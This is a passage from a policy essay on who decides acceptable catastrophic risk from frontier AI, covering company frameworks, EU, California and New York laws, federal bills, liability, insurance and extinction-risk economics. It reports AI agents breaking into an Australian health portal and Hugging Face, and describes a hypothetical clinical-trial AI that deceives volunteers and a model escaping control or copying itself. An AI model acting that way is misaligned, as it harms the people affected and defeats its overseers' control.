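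OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had not published the revision when Astra came out, and it had continued smaller-scale work throughout. OpenAI can reply that it did not confirm the rating until September 1, by which time it had built the safeguards and described what a Critical model needs, and the rule can be read that way. But OpenAI settled what the Critical standard meant after it had the model, and announced in the same post that the model met it.

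Anthropic withheld a model that no threshold covered, and OpenAI released one two days after placing it at the level where its own rules mentioned halting. Someone who had read both companies' frameworks at the start of the year would probably have expected Anthropic to release its model and OpenAI to withhold its own.

### Deciding for everyone else

The people who approve a release work for the company that will earn money from it, while the risk extends to people who have never used its products. Both companies accepted real delays in 2026 despite this incentive, but it still gives outsiders reason to distrust a judgement of "sufficient" that they cannot check.

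The frameworks do best on Daniels and Sabin's condition of publicity. Both companies publish reasons, and OpenAI disclosed findings about Astra that it could have kept quiet. Outsiders have almost no way to appeal. Employees of both companies can report violations, and Anthropic shares each complete Risk Report with at least 200 of its staff, but a hospital that fears a cyberattack has no way to challenge a release. Enforcement is also mostly internal. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the reviewers do not judge whether its decisions were good. Even basic facts can be hard to establish. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July, which OpenAI denies.

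Both companies have recently let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot block publication. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations. OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

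Such access could uncover weaknesses that a company has missed or not announced. OpenAI admitted in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools, and it has since extended the monitoring. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But METR can only publish its findings, while a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change.

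The companies' main defence is that the science is too immature for fixed limits. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards will be enough. Independent researchers largely agree that this is difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk.

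This is a good reason to revise tests and safeguards often, but it doesn't explain why a company should choose how much risk other people must bear, a question that better science would not settle either. It also doesn't excuse the weakest scores in the 2025 assessment. The median company got zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve got zero for internal audit, though neither requires new science.

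The companies also know best how their models behave, and the evaluators' access only partly closes that gap. But the danger also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well hospitals or power grids would withstand it, and governments are better placed to know both. Anthropic itself writes that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

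## Laws and bills that would take the decision from AI companies

Anthropic wants outsiders to govern every AI developer, but this has happened only in part. Europe, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, and stricter proposals are before the US Congress. The five main texts differ over who sets the acceptable level of risk, and two of them give no one the power to stop a model.

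| | What counts as catastrophe | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can stop a model | On what proof | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, with no number | Each developer, under the AI Office's supervision | European Commission | No stated likelihood of harm | Developer, in the EU's courts |
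| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Each developer | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Each developer | Nobody | None | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Same figures as California | Congress by formula, which Commerce and licensed evaluators apply | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Developer, at a hearing and then in court |
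| Anthropic's October 2026 draft | Same figures as California | Nobody in government | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk, which Commerce must show in court | Developer, in court |

The American figures set how severe a harm must be, but none of these texts specifies how likely it must be. California's law and the FRONTIER Act cover "foreseeable and material" risks. A 1-in-10 chance of 51 deaths is surely material, but somebody will have to decide whether a 1-in-100,000 chance is.

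### Europe lets developers write the criteria

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, but the Act sets no numerical limit on how much may remain.

A code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how to comply. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories divide each main danger into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and explain why they regard the remaining risk as acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may not release a model that fails their own criteria. They send their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

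The developer therefore still sets the level, but officials can now demand documents, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2, 2026.

Incident reporting has been an early test of the system. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software. It has not disclosed whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental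 rights. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system but does no lasting damage, the break-in may fall outside this definition. The AI Office might then never hear of it, even though it is a sign that the developer's criteria are too loose.

### California and New York make promises binding

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, writing that its requirements would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

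SB 53 still lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. It gave no official the power to object when Anthropic dropped its promise about acceptable risk in the law's second month.

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislators passed in June 2025, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of it with rules close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. California's governor had vetoed a similar limit on releases in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, also finds that modest laws that mirror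 industry practice have passed and stricter bills have failed.

### A formula from Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led Trahan to support an earlier draft. The bill goes further than the state laws by defining an acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

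This test could be very permissive. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits, and officials count each death as a $14.2 million loss, as the US Department of Transportation does. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would then be a $142 billion loss, and the model would pass if the yearly chance of that disaster were below about 7 percent. By comparison, Britain's limit for an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site is a 1 in 5,000 chance per year.

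The test can also excuse a developer from taking cheap precautions. If the chance of the disaster were 2 percent and a $1 million filter could halve it, the model would pass without the filter. Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule would require the company to buy it. Officials could read the American formula more strictly, since the bill does not set a value for a death or a method for handling uncertain estimates.

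A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license private evaluators after finding their methods good enough to apply the formula. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. The evaluator would report to the company and the government at least every six months. It could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to fail, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer had not fixed it.

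A model that fails the formula does not automatically come off the market. To halt one, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. Suppose an evaluator identifies such a risk on June 1:

1. The evaluator has 72 hours to tell the Secretary, who could issue a provisional order on June 4. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
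2. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding, and can renew it by making a new finding.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it as arbitrary or unlawful.

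The Secretary could stop development and internal use as well as public release. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face ten years in prison. The procedure gives the developer several chances to be heard, but gives none to a hospital that thinks the Secretary has acted too slowly.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois bill as targets of that clause.

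### Anthropic's draft puts a judge first

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a different bill, which Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to halt a model, so in the June example the model would stay in use until the department had persuaded a judge.

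According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not mention the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim praises the draft's rules on company security and its coverage of AI that automates AI research.

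Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints a defense of the bill by Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that officials could abuse it. He compared the draft to how courts already handle urgent chemical and workplace dangers. He also conceded that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever uses it, and promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

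The fear of abuse has some basis. Mowshowitz writes that the government has already blocked a model, Claude Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". The Institute for Law & AI says officials rely on powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give the company no due process, which it calls a serious problem. But the FRONTIER Act provides a prompt hearing after the order, which would meet most of this concern. The act also makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

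### Amodei's plan, and the charge of capture

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more than the company's draft contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and government power to control the pace of the most advanced work, including by blocking risky training. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

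The newest idea is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations of such models a year, however fast the company's AI researchers became. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), which would allow 26 generations a year. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

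An inspector could enforce a waiting period by checking dates, which is far easier than estimating the chance of a pandemic. But somebody would still have to define "much stronger" and decide how much risk is acceptable when the period ends. The delay would reduce the danger only if the company used it for testing and repairs.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by backing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic already pays for outside evaluators and would lose little if the law required them of everyone. Its share price rose about 8 percent after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected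 the plan to hurt it, though they may have been reacting to something else.

The speed limit is weak evidence for the charge, because it would slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, while others caught up. The October draft is stronger evidence. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had asked Congress in June to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous models. The bill it then circulated would have made that authority hard to use against any developer. A company can sincerely support regulation and still draft a version that suits itself, so legislators have good reason to use its ideas but write the bill themselves.

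### Should Congress set the level or delegate it?

Congress wrote an acceptable level of risk into law in 1958 and left almost no room for judgement. The Delaney Clause barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the ban came to cover risks that Congress had never considered. When the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused tumors in rats, Congress kept it on sale. Congress did not replace the rule for pesticide residues until 1996, when it adopted a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm.

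Fixed technical rules would go out of date much faster in AI. The Foundation for American Innovation praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping today's safety standards out of the statute, because it says they will soon be wrong or irrelevant. But the bill's own threshold could become outdated. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that number but not lower it. If better methods let someone build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of that computing power, the agency could not bring it under the law.

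Obernolte and Trahan took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. But the bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it will expire with this Congress in early January. Its sponsors would then have to start again under Democratic majorities in both houses.

An agency can act faster only if it has enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. Under the proposal, a government testing center would have to evaluate each model before release, but it could not block one. The company could go ahead if the center missed a deadline, so the rule would restrain companies only as far as the center could keep up. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier labs, government assessors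 might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Private evaluators would also have so few potential customers that offending one could cost them a fifth of the possible business.

For 40 years, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In 2024, the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to decide for themselves what the statute means. Judges still generally respect an agency's findings of fact, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would probably accept Commerce's finding that a model could help someone make a virus, but might decide independently whether an "impending" risk can be a year away, or whether a model's "benefits" include its developer's profits.

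Judges have filled such gaps before. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, because the workplace safety agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a "significant" risk. The lead opinion suggested that a 1-in-1,000 chance of death might well be significant and that one in a billion clearly was not. The agency then used 1 in 1,000 as a benchmark for decades, although Congress had never voted for that number.

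This is a strong reason for Congress to state a likelihood as well as a severity. It could set the highest yearly chance it will tolerate of a disaster that kills, say, 10,000 people, and leave the agency to choose the tests and safeguards. Like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, the limit could guide the agency before anyone can check whether a model meets it. An expiry date after a few years would force legislators to reconsider the limit. A similar date in the Delaney Clause would have spared them much of the trouble it caused. The main obstacle is that few legislators want to vote for such a number.

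Delegating the decision to an agency makes it easier to correct mistakes, but also easier to weaken good rules. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would be an appointee of the Secretary of Commerce, so a new administration could change direction within months, as Trump did with his 2025 order to the nuclear regulator. A model can be harder to take back than a rule, because no agency can recall the copies once a developer lets people download it.

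### People who share the risk without a vote

The Australian breach shows how little control other countries have over American AI companies. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Australians had not elected any of the officials who could have made OpenAI operate more carefully.

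The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries applies wherever the victims live. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US government, and foreigners would have no part in the hearings. Federal guidance has also traditionally directed agencies to focus on costs and benefits to Americans. The EU has more influence because American companies want to sell there, but its 450 million people are about one in 18 of those at risk.

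International law partly addresses harm that one country causes in another. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that had damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission drafted articles that would require a state to assess the danger of cross-border harm, notify the countries at risk and consult them. The articles expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. But they are not binding, and they cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, which might leave out a cyberattack.

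Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier labs to negotiate a common framework for doing so that third parties could verify. It could bind developers in several countries sooner than a treaty would. But the companies would still choose the acceptable level of risk, and rivals who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law.

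Governments have so far found it easier to agree on prohibitions. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. A red line forbids an action, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without permission, whatever its benefits. Countries that disagree on the value of a life can still agree on a ban. A government can obey the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons by keeping AI out of the chain of command. But a developer can only make unauthorized copying unlikely, so a ban on it would still need to set a maximum acceptable probability.

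In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants these principles in place before a British AI law, so Britain would be asking other countries for independent checks that it does not yet require at home.

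The disclosure rule could help soonest if it required a developer's government to warn any country that a model had harmed. According to Amodei, the United States and China have already taken steps toward a hotline for AI incidents, but it would not cover a country in Australia's position. The United States and China are both members of the G20, as are the EU and the African Union, so the compact would bring the main developers' governments together with representatives of most of the people exposed. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which together have more than 400 million people, are not members.

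## Liability and insurance as a price on AI catastrophe

Few legislators want to vote for a maximum yearly chance of disaster. A market could set a limit without a vote if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused. Calabresi described this method in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A company that pays for its accidents will prevent those that cost less to prevent than to pay for, and the rest will remain.

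Suppose a developer faces a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $10 billion. Its expected damages are $100 million a year, and it can add three safeguards in turn:

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Chance of accident | Expected damages avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $20 million | 1% to 0.4% | $60 million |
| Monitoring | $10 million | 0.4% to 0.2% | $20 million |
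| Longer testing | $15 million | 0.2% to 0.1% | $10 million |

The company buys the filter and the monitoring but skips the longer testing. Its choices set the acceptable risk at 0.2 percent a year, a figure nobody proposed. If testing gets cheaper, the risk falls again without a new rule. No official has to understand the model as well as its developer does.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

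Now suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would reject a $6 billion safeguard that halved the risk, because that would reduce its expected loss by only $5 billion. The same safeguard would spare everyone else $500 billion in expected harm.

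Once damages exceed the company's wealth, a worse disaster costs it nothing more. The company would not pay even the $10 billion if the disaster killed the people who would sue or destroyed the courts.

An accident smaller than an AI catastrophe has already cost more than the liable company could pay. Japanese law put no cap on what a nuclear operator owed after an accident, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay. The government had to fund the compensation and take control of the company.

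### Charging for near misses

American law doesn't yet make AI developers pay for all the harm they cause, even when they could afford to. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer skipped a reasonable precaution. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others. In the same way, a developer that ran the standard tests would probably win, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

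Weil responds to the objection that this would hold back useful AI by arguing that if the benefits outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to bear the cost. That is less convincing when many of the benefits go to people who aren't customers. A developer whose model leads to a cheap new medicine collects only part of the medicine's value but would pay for all of the harm the model caused.

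Strict liability doesn't solve the problem that a company can't pay more than it has. Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts add to compensation, as the jury did in the Pinto case. He would use them after near misses, when the company can still pay. In his example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system has deceived people against its makers' wishes, and a shrewder one might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as compensate the volunteers.

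The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the $100 trillion example, with 100 near misses for every catastrophe, a developer with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe can expect one near miss, and a $1 trillion penalty would make it count the full risk. With only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the developer has roughly a 10 percent chance of a near miss. Because it still cannot lose more than $1 trillion, it would count about $100 billion, a tenth of the real expected loss. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may have to require approval before models are released.

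Warnings before a catastrophe may be fairly common in hacking. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal without causing one. But a group that used AI to make a virus might give no warning before its first attack.

American courts would also have to depart from their usual practice. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a near miss that did $10 million of harm, that suggests a limit of less than $100 million, but Weil's method might call for billions. The limit isn't absolute, because the Court has sometimes considered the harm a defendant's conduct could have caused. Still, a penalty in the billions would probably need a new law and would face a constitutional challenge.

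Large penalties also give companies a reason to hide near misses. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Easing liability would weaken the incentive Weil wants to create. A law could limit the conflict by requiring companies to report every incident and reserving the largest penalties for those that conceal one.

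### Making insurers share the loss

Weil has since argued, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, for compulsory liability insurance. Auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest, whereas insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. If the law required $50 billion of cover, an insurer that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of a full claim would have to charge at least $500 million a year. If the developer could convince the insurer that the chance was 0.1 percent, the premium could fall to $50 million, so the developer would have reason to spend up to $450 million a year on safeguards and on evidence that they work. The developer also pays the premium before any disaster, so it has this incentive even if its managers don't believe one will happen.

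But insurers can go bankrupt too. All American property and casualty insurers together hold a little over $1 trillion in capital, which also has to cover fires, storms and car crashes. Compulsory insurance would therefore raise the amount at stake only modestly, and a $100 trillion disaster would still far exceed it.

Insurers also fear claims that arrive all at once. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) models a malicious program spreading through a widely used operating system and estimates the losses on 61 insurers' policies, which bring in $4.17 billion in premiums a year. The average loss is $239 million a year, about 6 percent of premiums, but the loss in the worst year in a thousand is $49 billion, nearly 12 years of premiums. A flaw in a popular AI model could likewise hit thousands of policyholders on the same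 day.

### What insurers will sell now

Many insurers are trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Jergler (2026) reported in July, in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, that they appeared to be preparing to do so. Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their policies. Most insurers' policies don't mention AI, as Rosanes (2026) points out in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so insurers and customers may end up disputing claims after the harm is done.

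Some firms do sell AI cover, though for much smaller losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, for losses when an AI product performs badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million to businesses whose AI agents pass its audit. Prices for such cover are mostly private. The nearest public figure is for cyber insurance. In 2024 insurers charged $4.79 billion for up to $1.94 trillion of cyber cover, or about $2,500 per $1 million.

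Leading AI developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not get as much cover for new AI risks as its possible lawsuits might require. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover.

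If a law required developers to carry $50 billion of insurance today, they would probably find nobody to sell it. The requirement would then work as a ban, unless the government took on part of the loss.

### A cap with the government behind it

The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. In the 1950s insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies would not build without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the public money with a shared fund. Owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor. If an accident costs more, the owners of every American reactor pay up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if that is not enough.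 By comparison, compensation and clean-up after Fukushima will cost Japan roughly $100 billion.

People living near planned reactors challenged the cap, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, partly because of Congress's promise. Victims get faster and more certain payment under the Act, but reactor owners don't pay for the worst accidents. Weil therefore thinks a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims. The cap is easier to defend for reactors because regulators also know how to write rules that make them safe, which he thinks nobody could yet do for AI.

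The shared fund may be worth copying without the cap. It gives every reactor owner a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. If five AI developers each owed up to $50 billion after a disaster at any one of them, each would have reason to inspect the others. But their combined $250 billion would cover only 0.25% of a $100 trillion loss.

Public backing also needs a justification. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) notes that governments support vaccines and energy because the public clearly benefits from them, and asks why taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies whose public benefit is less clear.

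### How America insures terrorism

The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, much as they are now excluding AI. A 2002 law requires them to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government shares the largest losses.

If an insurer earned $2 billion in eligible premiums last year and owes $1.4 billion after an attack, it first pays a deductible of 20 percent of its premiums, or $400 million. The government then pays 80 percent of the remaining $1 billion, and the insurer pays the other $200 million. The scheme starts only when the industry's losses from attacks in a year pass $200 million. Once those losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more. In Insurance Journal's *Actuaries to White House* (2006), the American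 Academy of Actuaries estimated that a large chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological attack on New York could cause $778 billion in insured losses, nearly eight times the cap.

After smaller attacks, the Treasury must recover 140 percent of what it paid through a surcharge on commercial policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. RAND estimated that, compared with having no scheme, the scheme would save taxpayers money after an attack like any in the past but cost them more if losses passed about $50 billion.

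The scheme has kept terrorism insurance available and fairly cheap, at 1 to 2 percent of eligible premiums. But insurers pay nothing in advance for the government's protection, so the price leaves out much of the risk of the worst attacks. The scheme also covers only harm that a person caused in order to coerce the public or influence the government, which would exclude many AI disasters, such as one caused by a system that escaped its developer's control. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) makes a similar objection to using the scheme for cyberattacks, because most of them aren't terrorism.

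### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

Another part of the scheme may be easier to apply to AI. Every year the Treasury makes up an attack and requires the larger insurers to calculate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists fly a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, while others use malware against a large cloud provider. Insurers put their losses at about $14.6 billion, of which the government would pay $4.8 billion. The cyberattack accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total, a share officials might not have guessed from the scenario alone.

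The exercise doesn't ask how likely the attack is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add that question and apply the method to AI:

1. An agency writes a detailed story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes five vials of it in a borrowed laboratory, and leaves traces in 20 New York subway cars that carry 5,000 people.
2. Underwriters, the specialists who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
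3. They also update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
4. The agency multiplies each likelihood by its cost and adds up the results.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, and then writes another story.

Suppose underwriters estimate that one scenario has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, for an expected loss of $2 billion a year. If analysts who look only at past events have a one-in-five chance of thinking of that scenario unprompted, they will count $400 million of the expected loss on average and miss the other $1.6 billion. The paper recommends keeping the people who write the scenarios separate from the underwriters, so that the underwriters can give little weight to a scenario that is frightening but implausible.

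The likelihood estimates remain the weak part. The chance of a nerve agent attack on those exact subway cars is almost zero, so underwriters have to judge a whole class of similar attacks, for which nobody has a record. The paper's mathematics assumes that mistakes about costs average out to zero, but they won't if most underwriters share a wrong assumption, as experts did in the early 1980s when they thought AIDS appeared within a year or two of infection.

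Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, propose that the US government run an exercise of this kind for AI. The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. They concede that an AI disaster could spread worldwide and set off others, which a scenario about one building or city would not capture. They answer that people also thought terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that the industry now thrives. But the Federal Insurance Office concludes that private insurers still could not carry terrorism risk alone, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the exercise would be worth a few million dollars a year, even if its first estimates were poor, because no government has such estimates now.

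### Paying for a risk is not the same as having permission

A price shows what a developer will pay to run a risk, but the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and the legal scholar Douglas Melamed distinguished between consenting to a sale and being compensated for a loss. A homeowner can refuse to sell at any price, but someone whose house burns down in an accident has to accept what a court thinks it was worth. Liability puts everyone threatened by AI in the second position. A developer that expected large enough profits could run almost any risk, provided it could pay the damages. Because damages for a death depend heavily on lost earnings, endangering poor people would also cost the developer less.

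Legislatures can also remove liability. A 2005 law shields American gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and 47 states once protected blood suppliers. AI companies could seek the same protection, so the level of risk that liability and insurance allow would still depend on politics.

Supporters of pricing can reply that politicians prefer to hide risks, while insurers have to estimate them to do business. None of the main laws and bills on frontier AI gives a likelihood, but an insurer that sells $1 billion of cover for $10 million is betting that the chance of a full claim is below 1 percent. Anthropic told investors that a disaster might be too big to insure, and it did so because a company selling shares has to disclose such risks.

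That is a good reason to ask insurers how large the risk is, but it doesn't give them authority to decide how much is acceptable. A refusal to insure also doesn't necessarily mean the risk is high. Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, as EconoFact notes, so they might refuse coverage even if AI were fairly safe.

Catastrophe bonds could make the estimates public. Investors in these bonds lose their money if a specified disaster happens, so the extra interest they demand suggests how likely they think it is. Carpenter and colleagues report that some writers have proposed such bonds for AI. They might work for a cyberattack that costs $50 billion. But they would reveal almost nothing about the chance of human extinction, because investors who expected to die with everyone else would have no reason to demand extra interest.

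## Economists' calculations of tolerable extinction risk

Markets cannot price extinction, so economists have tried to calculate the tolerable risk directly by asking how much a good outcome from AI would be worth.

The economists imagine a planner who wants the best for everyone and scores extinction as zero. Suppose the future without advanced AI is worth 100 points to this planner, and a future in which AI goes well is worth 125. At a 20 percent risk of extinction, AI offers an 80 percent chance of 125 points, which is worth 100 on average, so the planner would be indifferent and would accept any smaller risk. The highest tolerable risk is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare if AI goes well, here 1 − 100/125, or 20 percent. The disputes are mostly about what to count in those two welfare figures.

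### Forty years of fast growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) considers an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to work out what they would imply. A planner chooses how many years to run the AI, after which consumption stays at the level it has reached.

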